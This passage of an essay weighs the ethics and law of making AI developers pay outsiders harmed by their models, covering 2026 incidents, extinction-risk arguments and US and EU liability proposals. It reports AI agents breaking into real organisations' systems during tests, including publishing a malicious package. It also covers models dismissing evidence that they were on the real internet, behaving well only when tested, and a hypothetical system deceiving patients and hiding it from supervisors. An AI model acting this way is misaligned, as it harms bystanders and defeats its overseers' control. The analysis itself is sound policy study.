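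The agents' conduct is closer to that of the ship's crew in *Vincent* than an escape of fumes is, because the agents deliberately used someone else's property for their own purposes. But the crew faced an emergency, while the agents were only trying to pass an exercise. Papayannis distinguishes reasons for taking a risk from reasons for causing harm. Here, OpenAI had good reasons to test its models, but nobody had a good reason to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI would then owe compensation for a wrong that nobody at the company intended. Forlini notes that the law has not settled whether such agents count as part of the company.

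Hugging Face never agreed to bear the risk of OpenAI's test, and OpenAI could hardly have asked everyone with a computer on the internet. The "near zero" standard for bystanders to infection studies seems right for hacking tests too, since the company running the test can isolate its computers and would bear the burden of doing so. Contractualists could reach a similar conclusion. People who own computers could reasonably reject a principle that allowed unmonitored hacking tests. They would have less reason to reject isolated and monitored tests with guaranteed compensation, because the test results help protect them.

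Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences (Novak 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). The sum, which is not a measured loss, looks more like what Hayenhjelm calls apologetic compensation.

### Anthropic's incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs of its model, Claude. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In one run it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In four others it attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database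 holding several hundred rows of the company's data.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That risk might seem negligible in any single test, but the activity level was high enough to produce three victims. A court that looked only at the care taken in each run would miss the effect of the number of runs.

Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developer intends. In September 2026 it revised that view and reported a fourth incident. It now thinks the models dismissed strong evidence that they were on the real internet, and it says their conduct showed "recklessness". A court applying negligence would judge the company rather than the models, and the evidence about the company is mixed. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of this behaviour, though its checks before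 release gave no warning of anything so severe. As far as its reports show, it had no alarm like OpenAI's of 27 June. But it accepts that careful checks of the internet connection could have prevented the incidents, and such checks cost little. It therefore probably failed the cost-benefit test too, though less clearly than OpenAI did.

An outside firm, Irregular, built the test environments. A strict rule like the one in *Rylands*, where contractors had built the reservoir, would make Anthropic pay compensation no matter which company made the mistake. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that statement is not about compensation.

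The two victims Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed anything, and without the company's own search they would probably never have known they had a claim. Strict liability gives a company a reason to avoid such harm only if someone discovers it, and a company that had to pay for all the harm it found would have less reason to look. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million records, though no liability rule required it to.

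### A risk of killing everyone

The accounts so far assume that some victims will survive to be compensated. The philosopher and mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers a model that might escape human control and kill everybody. He gives the example of a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a drawbridge as it opens, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has even more reason for restraint, because the stakes are far greater, nobody knows the odds, and the company, unlike the driver, doesn't ask the people it puts at risk.

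No activity has zero risk, so Häggström asks how small the chance of killing everyone would have to be to be acceptable. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths among 8 billion people is 8,000. He does not think this settles the matter, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions, as in Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven justifies a religious life. Counting future generations makes this problem worse, since if 10 quadrillion people might still be born, the same risk means 10 billion expected lives lost. Häggström leaves them out because he considers the people alive now reason enough for caution.

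Taken at face value, the cost-benefit test is very strict here. In the release example, 8,000 expected deaths at $10 million a life amount to $80 billion, sixteen times the $5 billion gain. That release would pass only if the chance of killing everyone were below about 1 in 16 million. A model worth $100 to each of a billion people would pass even if that chance were one in a million, though nobody could show that it was so low.

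Some people would accept much higher odds. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction at which a person would still let AI development continue, and set his own at 2%. Aaronson's reason is that AI might save humanity from other threats. Cost-benefit analysis would value a 2% risk of death at $200,000 for each person alive, so AI would have to bring everyone gains of that size to justify the risk.

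Häggström warns against applying a figure like Aaronson's 2% to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be about 49%. As Häggström states it, Aaronson's figure covers continued AI development as a whole, so if 35 releases split that risk equally, each would carry about 1 in 1,700. The 49% also depends on the risks being independent. If the uncertainty is whether one widely used training method is safe, surviving the first release makes the second less dangerous, and the total risk rises more slowly. But surviving earlier releases is weaker evidence of safety when each new model is much more capable than the last.

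Häggström puts the current risk in double-digit percentages. He does not derive that estimate and accepts that others may contest it, but he thinks developers should have to show before release that the risk is small. He doubts that their testing can show this. He thinks the similar frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share two weaknesses. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test. Anthropic's incidents support the first point, since its earlier tests had never included an exercise of the kind that went wrong, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction.

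Promising compensation afterward can't make the risk permissible, because nobody would be left to receive it. For the same reason, the prospect of paying gives the developer no reason to take care. Hayenhjelm's rule against risks of harm that people could not repair would forbid the release. McCarthy's Direct Payment Rule still works in principle, because it pays people before anything happens. Payment for a one-in-a-million risk of death would be about $10 per person, or $80 billion in all, which again is far more than the release is worth.

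Contractualism is surprisingly lax here. On the ex ante view, the release is wrong because a risk worth $10 to each outsider is a slightly stronger complaint than a user's loss of $8. But if the same $4 billion went to 200 million users at $20 each, the release would be permissible, although the total harm is unchanged. On the ex post view, Endörfer, who would forbid holiday flights, might permit a release with 8,000 expected deaths, because it will almost certainly kill nobody. Both views consider people one at a time, so neither gives weight to the fact that everyone would die together.

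### Asking everyone

Häggström accepts Hansson's argument that informed consent can't work for projects that affect so many people. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He adds that even a safe transition would disrupt every kind of work, which gives people another reason to want a vote.

Democratic approval is a more practical demand than unanimity, but the people at risk live in every country, while the companies are based in only a few. Voters in the United States are a small minority of those exposed, so relying on an American election is a little like letting a town outvote the households downwind of its factory. Children can't vote either, and they have the most years to lose. An international agreement among elected governments would come closer to consent, though it would not mean that everyone had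 consented.

### The cost of waiting and the argument from competitors

Delaying a model's release can also lead to deaths. Suppose a model would help to discover medicines that save 100,000 lives a year. If another year of safety work cut the chance of killing all 8 billion people by 1 in 100,000, the delay would save 80,000 expected lives and lose 100,000. If it cut the chance by 1 in 50,000, the delay would save 160,000. The case for waiting therefore depends on how much a year of safety work would reduce the risk, which nobody can measure this precisely. But if Häggström's estimate is anywhere near right, even a tiny proportional reduction would justify the delay.

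The people exposed to the risks of a model's release also share in its benefits more widely than those exposed to the glue factory's risks do. This weakens the complaint that one group gains while another bears the danger, but doesn't remove it, since the companies' owners gain far more than most. Even among the exposed, a patient who will die without a new medicine might reasonably accept a risk that a healthy ten-year-old would refuse.

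Developers also argue that if they held back, somebody less careful would build the same thing. If that is true, holding back would avoid little expected harm, and only the harm avoided matters on the cost-benefit test. The argument is strongest for misuse, because when several models can already help a terrorist design a weapon, one more may add little. The argument is much weaker for harm done by a company's own models, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not take the place of a break-in by another developer's agents.

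Even for misuse, the argument can leave most of the harm unaccounted for. Suppose the first release of a dangerous capability causes $2 billion of expected harm, and each later release adds $0.1 billion. If five developers release, the total is $2.4 billion. Each can truthfully say that it added only $0.1 billion to the harm from the other four releases. Those shares add up to $0.5 billion, so the remaining $1.9 billion is not attributed to any developer.

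Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and recommends that third parties judge the safety of every frontier developer. That is sensible, and until it happens a careful developer may do some good by staying at the frontier. But a company has an obvious interest in believing that its rivals won't stop. Anthropic promises to delay if it has clear evidence of a lead, but concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it has one. A developer can stop alone, at least for a while. In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run of one kind after the Hugging Face incident, at what it described as significant cost.

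The argument from competitors also concerns only whether to release a model. Someone the model injures may still have a claim even if another company's model would have injured her the next month, just as the passenger of Simons's careless taxi driver has a claim.

### How the accounts decide the three cases

The first column assumes the developer took every precaution the test requires. The last column assumes the same $5 billion of benefits and a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone.

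| Account | Release with a 1% chance of $200 billion in harm | Break-in at Hugging Face | Release that might kill everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost-benefit test with negligence** | Permissible; owes nothing | Probably careless; pays | Wrong, since the harm outweighs the gain |
| **Strict liability as an incentive** | Worth releasing, but the developer won't unless it has under $100 billion or a subsidy | Pays, however careful | Liability has no effect; regulators must decide |
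| **Rights, with a debt for crossing them** | If permissible, pays anyone harmed | No justification for the break-in; pays | No debt could be paid |
| **Nonreciprocal risk (Fletcher)** | Permissible; pays | Pays, however careful | Gives a claim that nobody could bring |
| **Fair shares (Keating)** | Permissible if harm is reparable; users share the cost | Pays, as a characteristic risk of hacking tests | Needs more precaution than the cost-benefit test requires |
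| **Consent** | Wrong without every outsider's agreement | Wrong; Hugging Face never agreed | Wrong; Häggström would accept democratic consent |
| **Ex ante contractualism** | Permissible | Wrong without isolation and monitoring | Depends on how much each user gains |
| **Ex post contractualism** | Depends on whether the harm is foreseeable and payment certain | Wrong without isolation, monitoring and payment | May be permissible, because the deaths are so unlikely |

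## Proposals on who should pay when AI harms outsiders

Under several of these accounts, a developer would have to compensate the outsiders it injures even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. American law mostly does not require this, and politicians and campaigners have proposed various changes since the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What an outsider has to prove now

In the United States, an outsider who sues a developer for negligence has to prove that it failed to take reasonable care, that the failure caused her injury, and that the injury was foreseeable. Courts take a narrow view of care. The law professor Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that when an SUV runs somebody over, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth taking. He expects courts to treat AI the same way. If a developer does all the usual testing and safety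 training, and a criminal then bypasses the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam, Weil thinks the developer would probably owe the victims nothing, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The Institute for Law & AI similarly told senators that existing law would work well in some respects but do too little to deter criminal misuse.

The outsider also needs evidence held by the developer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, says that proving negligence or a defect is an impossible burden when a few laboratories keep their design and training choices secret.

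Product liability looks more promising, since a bystander can usually sue the maker of a defective product as a buyer can, without proving carelessness. But she has to prove a defect, and in many states that means applying the cost-benefit test again, as with the lawnmower that had no safety guard. Whether a model counts as a product is also unsettled. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that in *Garcia v. Character.AI* a court let a product liability claim go ahead against a chatbot's developer, though the person harmed was a user.

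The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, so it is little help when an AI agent breaks into a computer on its own. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Weil's warning that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. There are also few precedents on how to divide responsibility between a developer and the business that uses its model, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

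The European Union has gone further by revising its Product Liability Directive to treat software, including AI systems, as a product. The revised directive takes effect for newly released products on 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they may presume a defect if it refuses. Any individual who suffers a covered injury can claim, even if she never used the product. Companies can't claim, and nobody can claim for property used only for work, so the directive would not have helped Hugging Face.

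Reasonable care is no defence under the directive, but a developer may avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Countries may remove this defence. The defence resembles Fletcher's excuse of unavoidable ignorance, and it could matter a great deal for AI because developers often can't find a model's flaws before release.

### Weil's proposal

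In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes holding AI developers liable for harm even if they were not careless and the system had no defect. He starts from the economist's complaint that developers create risks that other people bear. The usual remedy is a tax, which works for carbon dioxide because each ton adds about the same harm, although nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil thinks liability suits AI better because nobody can say in advance how much danger a given decision adds, but people can often trace an injury to a particular system afterwards.

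His proposal has three parts. Courts or legislatures would make developers strictly liable by classing the creation of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting or keeping a tiger. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. When a model did harm that its developer could pay for, but there was reason to think the harm could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

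The first part may be harder for courts than Weil suggests, because an activity has to be uncommon to qualify. Few companies train frontier models, but courts could treat them as common, like gas mains, because hundreds of millions of people use them. Legislation would avoid this problem, and Weil prefers it anyway because companies need to know the rules before they act.

The insurance requirement gives a cautious third party a say in whether a model is released. A developer could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the developer could afford, or if investors put up enough money instead. Weil admits that this is partly regulation. Officials would have to estimate the most harm each model was likely to do, and nobody yet has a reliable method for doing so.

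Punitive damages are the most original part of Weil's proposal. Weil imagines a company that uses an AI system to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. When honest recruitment fails, the system deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that using such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would award each patient another $20 million in punitive damages, so that the total equals the $2 billion expected harm.

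### The arithmetic of a warning shot

Weil calls a payable accident of this kind a warning shot. Because a developer pays punitive damages only if one happens, the award has to depend on how often they happen. The formula is

award = (chance of catastrophe × harm it would do) ÷ chance of a warning shot

Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer and its insurer can pay at most $5 billion, so their expected payment for the catastrophe is only about $500,000. If the release also has a 10% chance of a warning shot, a $1 billion award in that event would raise the total expected payment to about $100 million.

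| Chance of a warning shot | Warning shots per catastrophe | Award needed | Most the developer can pay | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 1,000 | $1 billion | $5 billion | $100 million |
| **1%** | 100 | $10 billion | $5 billion | $50 million |
| **0.1%** | 10 | $100 billion | $5 billion | $5 million |

In the last row, the developer faces a twentieth of the risk it creates. Weil makes the same point with a rule of thumb. With 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the maximum insurable amount, but with only ten, they can cover only ten times that amount.

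His clinical trial example does not divide the expected harm by the chance that such a dangerous system causes an accident its developer can pay for. An award of $2 billion is right only if that chance is 100%. If it is one in ten, developers would pay $200 million on average for $2 billion of risk, so the court would have to award $20 billion.

With $50 billion of insurance, a developer could pay the full award in the middle row. But some American states, including California and New York, restrict insurance against punitive damages, so lawmakers would also have to change those rules.

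Courts would have to change other rules, including those on punitive damages. They normally award these only for malice or recklessness, and a careful developer has shown neither. They are also reluctant to award many times the victim's loss, and in the clinical trial the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil replies that punitive damages exist to correct payments that are too low to deter, and that state courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement.

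A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same estimate earlier, before the system has failed and revealed something about its weaknesses. Jurors would have that extra information, but hindsight would probably inflate their estimate, as it seemed to in the railway experiment. The best evidence might be the developer's own estimate of the risk, but if jurors punish companies for putting numbers on deaths, as they seemed to in Viscusi's experiment, developers would have a reason not to make such estimates.

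### Avoiding only the small accidents

Under this system a developer pays for catastrophic risk through small accidents, so it might prevent the small accidents and leave the catastrophic risk alone. The developer in the first row expects to pay $100 million. For $20 million, it can buy a patch that cuts the chance of a small accident from 10% to 1% but doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe. A deeper fix that halves the chance of both also costs $20 million.

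If the court's award stays at $1 billion, the patch saves the developer $90 million and the deeper fix saves it $50 million, so the developer buys the patch first. The deeper fix would then save only another $5 million, so the developer doesn't buy it, even though it would prevent $50 million of expected catastrophic harm.

A court that knew warning shots had become rarer would raise the award to $10 billion. The developer could pay only half of that, but the deeper fix would now save it $25 million and would be worth buying. The objection is most serious when courts can't tell how rare warning shots have become. They probably can't, since they see the accidents that happen but not the ones a patch prevented.

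Weil accepts that cheap ways of preventing accidents small enough to be compensated might not reduce the uninsurable risk in proportion, and that his proposal works badly if warning shots are rare. He sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but his own example gives one. The recruiting system revealed that it would deceive people for a small goal, while a system that understood its situation better might behave well until it had a chance at something bigger. Training that removed the clumsy deception might not remove this more patient kind.

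Events in 2026 partly support him. Developers have disclosed several cases of their models breaking into outside systems, so such warning shots don't seem rare. But a court can't award damages for a warning shot unless somebody sues, and Hugging Face chose to ask OpenAI for computing power instead.

### Regulation first, with liability filling the gaps

Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued in the online magazine Lawfare that tort law should be a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. According to Weil, they doubted that lawsuits could deal with very large harms, and thought courts would adapt too slowly, developers might underestimate the danger and carry on, and strict liability might hold back useful innovation.

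The two sides are closer than the title of Weil's reply suggests. He answers the worry about slow courts by asking for legislation and the worry about rash developers by asking for compulsory insurance. If warning shots turned out to be unlikely, he would consider government approval of models before release. He also lists harms that liability can't cover. Nobody could sue over election interference, for example. And if one company published a model that helped its rivals catch up, and this led another company to rush out something dangerous, the first company would not be liable.

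Weil's strongest argument against relying on regulation is that rules can require only known safety measures, and nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. A developer that has to pay for any harm its systems cause has a reason to look for better methods. According to Weil, his opponents accept that only strict liability creates this incentive, since negligence law requires no more than established practice. Shavell makes the same point about neglected research, and it is probably stronger for AI than for chemical tanks.

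Liability may still do little to improve safety. A developer can move to a country with weaker rules, and a court may be unable to collect from a developer that has no assets in the country where people were hurt. If a government took over the leading projects, the threat of damages would have even less effect, because officials respond more to politics than to costs.

### A cap on what developers owe

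Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung also suggested that the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 for nuclear power, might be a useful model. The Act limits what the industry has to pay after an accident and requires it to insure up to that limit, so the public bears any cost above it.

A version for AI could make liability strict but limited, and apply only to a narrow class of catastrophes. Liability could also be exclusive, meaning that victims could claim only against the developer and not against anyone who had used or adapted the model. Victims would know whom to claim against and would not have to prove fault. Insurers could estimate their potential losses, which might make them willing to offer cover and to inspect what they were covering.

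Weil objects that this treats liability as a way of compensating victims, when its main purpose should be to prevent the catastrophe. Suppose the cap is $10 billion and a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer's expected liability is only $10 million. He adds that the cap on nuclear liability did less damage because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe.

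A cap on liability matters only if the developer could otherwise have paid more. If the developer and its insurers have $10 billion in total, victims would receive no more under unlimited liability than under the cap. Weil's punitive damages might improve the developer's incentives in that case, but they would not help people hurt in the catastrophe. A capped scheme therefore seems better for victims of large accidents if the government promises to pay the rest. It seems worse for everyone's safety if no regulator is checking the developer.

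### Excusing careful people for the public's benefit

Defenders of negligence argue that AI will benefit many people who never pay for it, and that strict liability would deprive them of some of those benefits. Weil answers that such benefits justify a grant, tax credit or prize. These would serve the same purpose as the subsidy in the waste-treatment example. He would let developers leave some of their risks with other people only if making them pay would reduce public benefits by more than it reduced harm, and if there were no better way to reward those benefits.

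The weakness of this answer is political. Congress has allocated billions of dollars to AI subsidies, but there is no reason to think the amounts match the benefits, and a legislature can adopt strict liability without the subsidy. Weil thinks the existing subsidies make a further hidden one unnecessary, but "less necessary" would be more accurate.

Pearson (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, also argues from public benefit, but would protect a different group. The article proposes a "negligence shield" for people who use AI, because the models are too complex and unpredictable for users to answer for everything the models do. The shield is compatible with strict liability for developers. If both applied, an outsider hurt by a careful user's agent would claim from the company that built it, whereas with the shield alone she might recover nothing.

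### How jurors divide the blame

Whichever rule applies, a jury may have to divide responsibility between several people and companies. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens when jurors also blame the AI system, which can't be a defendant or pay anyone. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four stories. In one, criminals cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and faked a kidnapping. The others concerned a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of a business's data.

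The participants divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36%) had blamed the AI in at least one.

Suppose a juror divides the fault as one participant first did, with 10% on the victim, 40% on the deployer, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI. If the deployer took over the AI's share, it would carry 55%. The participant ended, however, with 25% on the victim, 30% on the deployer and 45% on the user. If the loss were $100,000 and the law deducted the victim's share, that change would reduce the victim's payment from $90,000 to $75,000.

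In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Part of this is arithmetic, because the remaining shares must still add up to 100%. After allowing for that, 26 of 95 verdicts (27%) still shifted blame away from the deployer. No comparison group divided the fault twice without hearing that AI can't bear it, so some participants may have changed their minds for other reasons. In every story the victim had also been somewhat careless, whereas someone who catches an engineered disease has done nothing a jury could blame. In that case, blame would be more likely to move to the user, who may have no money.

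Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI. The victim could collect the whole award from any one of them, and that party would then have to recover the others' shares. The EU directive has a similar rule when several businesses are liable. In the United States, such a rule might tempt a jury to invent a small degree of fault so that a rich company would pay.

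To test this, the researchers told some participants about rules that greatly change the payment for a small change in fault, and showed them the sums involved. Only 10 of 258 verdicts moved across the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned only about rules without a threshold. Nine of the ten moved in the victim's favour. The effect is small, but these people were judging alone, with no injured person in front of them. A company that had taken reasonable care would still owe nothing, so the proposal helps outsiders collect from careless companies but does not address residual risk.

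### Bills and lawsuits

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that is strict liability, but the law he relies on mostly does not hold careful developers liable. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force ordered companies to remedy "any and all harm" from incidents with their models, again without mentioning fault. It did not say what would happen to companies that refuse.

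Congress is considering both kinds of rule. On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue them. Of the federal proposals, it comes closest to what Weil wants for outsiders, though the published descriptions don't mention the punitive damages he proposes.

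The AI Agent Accountability Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, is narrower. It would amend the federal hacking law and bring criminal as well as civil liability. According to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agents were capable of it. Operators would be liable if they knew an agent would recklessly cause damage. So a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing, even to a company its agents had broken into. At a hearing on the subject, covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead.

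It is less clear how two earlier federal proposals would treat outsiders. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would allow claims for negligent design, failure to warn and breach of warranty, and strict liability for a defective product that is unreasonably dangerous, according to Bexis (2025), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers. But the headings in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* refer to harm "to business or consumer", which doesn't obviously include a person who bought nothing. A draft called the Trump America AI Act would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Such a duty can protect outsiders if harm to them was foreseeable, but it normally excuses developers who take care.

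A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead limit developers' civil liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, except where the developer was reckless or deliberately did wrong, NBC News reported. A developer that was only careless could therefore have some protection. Lummis says licensed professionals should be responsible for the advice they give, so an injured patient could still sue the doctor. That may be reasonable if the doctor can check the AI's advice, but much less so if the fault lies deep in the model.

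In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published two model bills for the states. The first, on catastrophic harm, would make frontier developers strictly liable, and victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. The second would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. It would rule out the defence that a model "acted on its own" and void contracts that pass a developer's liability on to smaller firms. The first bill applies strict liability to the harms a developer is least likely to be able to pay for, and leaves the smaller injuries that Weil's proposal depends on to other law.

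States are acting as well. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Because the suit alleges carelessness, the court may decide how much care a hacking test requires without deciding what a careful developer owes for harm. Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of having facilitated a deadly shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that the attorney general wants a law imposing fines and payments to victims when chatbots are involved in crimes. Those victims could include outsiders, such as people shot by a chatbot's user.

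| Law or proposal | Is reasonable care a defence? | Are outsiders covered? | Moral account that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US negligence law** | Yes | Yes | Cost-benefit test with negligence |
| **EU directive** | No, though an undiscoverable defect may be | Individuals, not companies | Fairness, with something like Fletcher's excuses |
| **Weil** | No | Yes | Strict liability as an incentive |
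| **Strict liability with a cap** | No | Yes, up to the cap | Fair shares (Keating), if the public pays the rest |
| **CLAIM Act draft** | No | Yes | Rights, nonreciprocal risk or fair shares |
| **Hawley-Murphy bill** | Yes, for developers | Yes, if hacked | Negligence |
| **AI LEAD Act** | For some claims | Doubtful | Fairness between sellers and customers |
| **Lummis bill** | Developers may need less than reasonable care | Their claim is mainly against the professional | Efficiency, if the public benefit is large enough |
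| **Model bill on catastrophic harm** | No | Yes, for catastrophes | Nonreciprocal risk |
| **California's suit** | In effect, yes | The state sues on the public's behalf | Negligence |

### Why the match matters

The three accounts discussed alongside the CLAIM Act agree that even a careful developer should pay, but disagree about why. Their reasons would matter once Congress had to fill in the details. Fletcher would excuse a developer that could not possibly have known of the danger. Keating would ask whether the developer's customers could share the cost. Someone who relies on rights would make the developer pay regardless of either consideration.

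Weil's proposal needs two justifications. Any of those three accounts would justify making the drug company pay each patient $100,000. None of them justifies the further $20 million each, because each patient lost $100,000 and the larger danger threatened everybody. If the $2 billion were compensation for that danger, McCarthy's Direct Payment Rule would divide it among all 8 billion people, who would get 25 cents each. The money goes to the patients because it changes the company's behaviour and gives somebody a reason to sue. Calabresi's idea of a tort fine would fit these purposes just as well, with most of the money going to a public fund that could pay the victims of a catastrophe.

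Compulsory insurance has the widest support, because economists, Simons, Endörfer and Keating all rely in some way on the injurer being able to pay. But the 2026 debate is less about insurance than about fault. The published descriptions of the CLAIM Act and the Hawley-Murphy bill concern when a developer is liable. A strong claim does an outsider little good if the developer is bankrupt.

None of these proposals would require outsiders' consent. Someone who believes in a strict right against risk would see them all as rules for paying people after wronging them.
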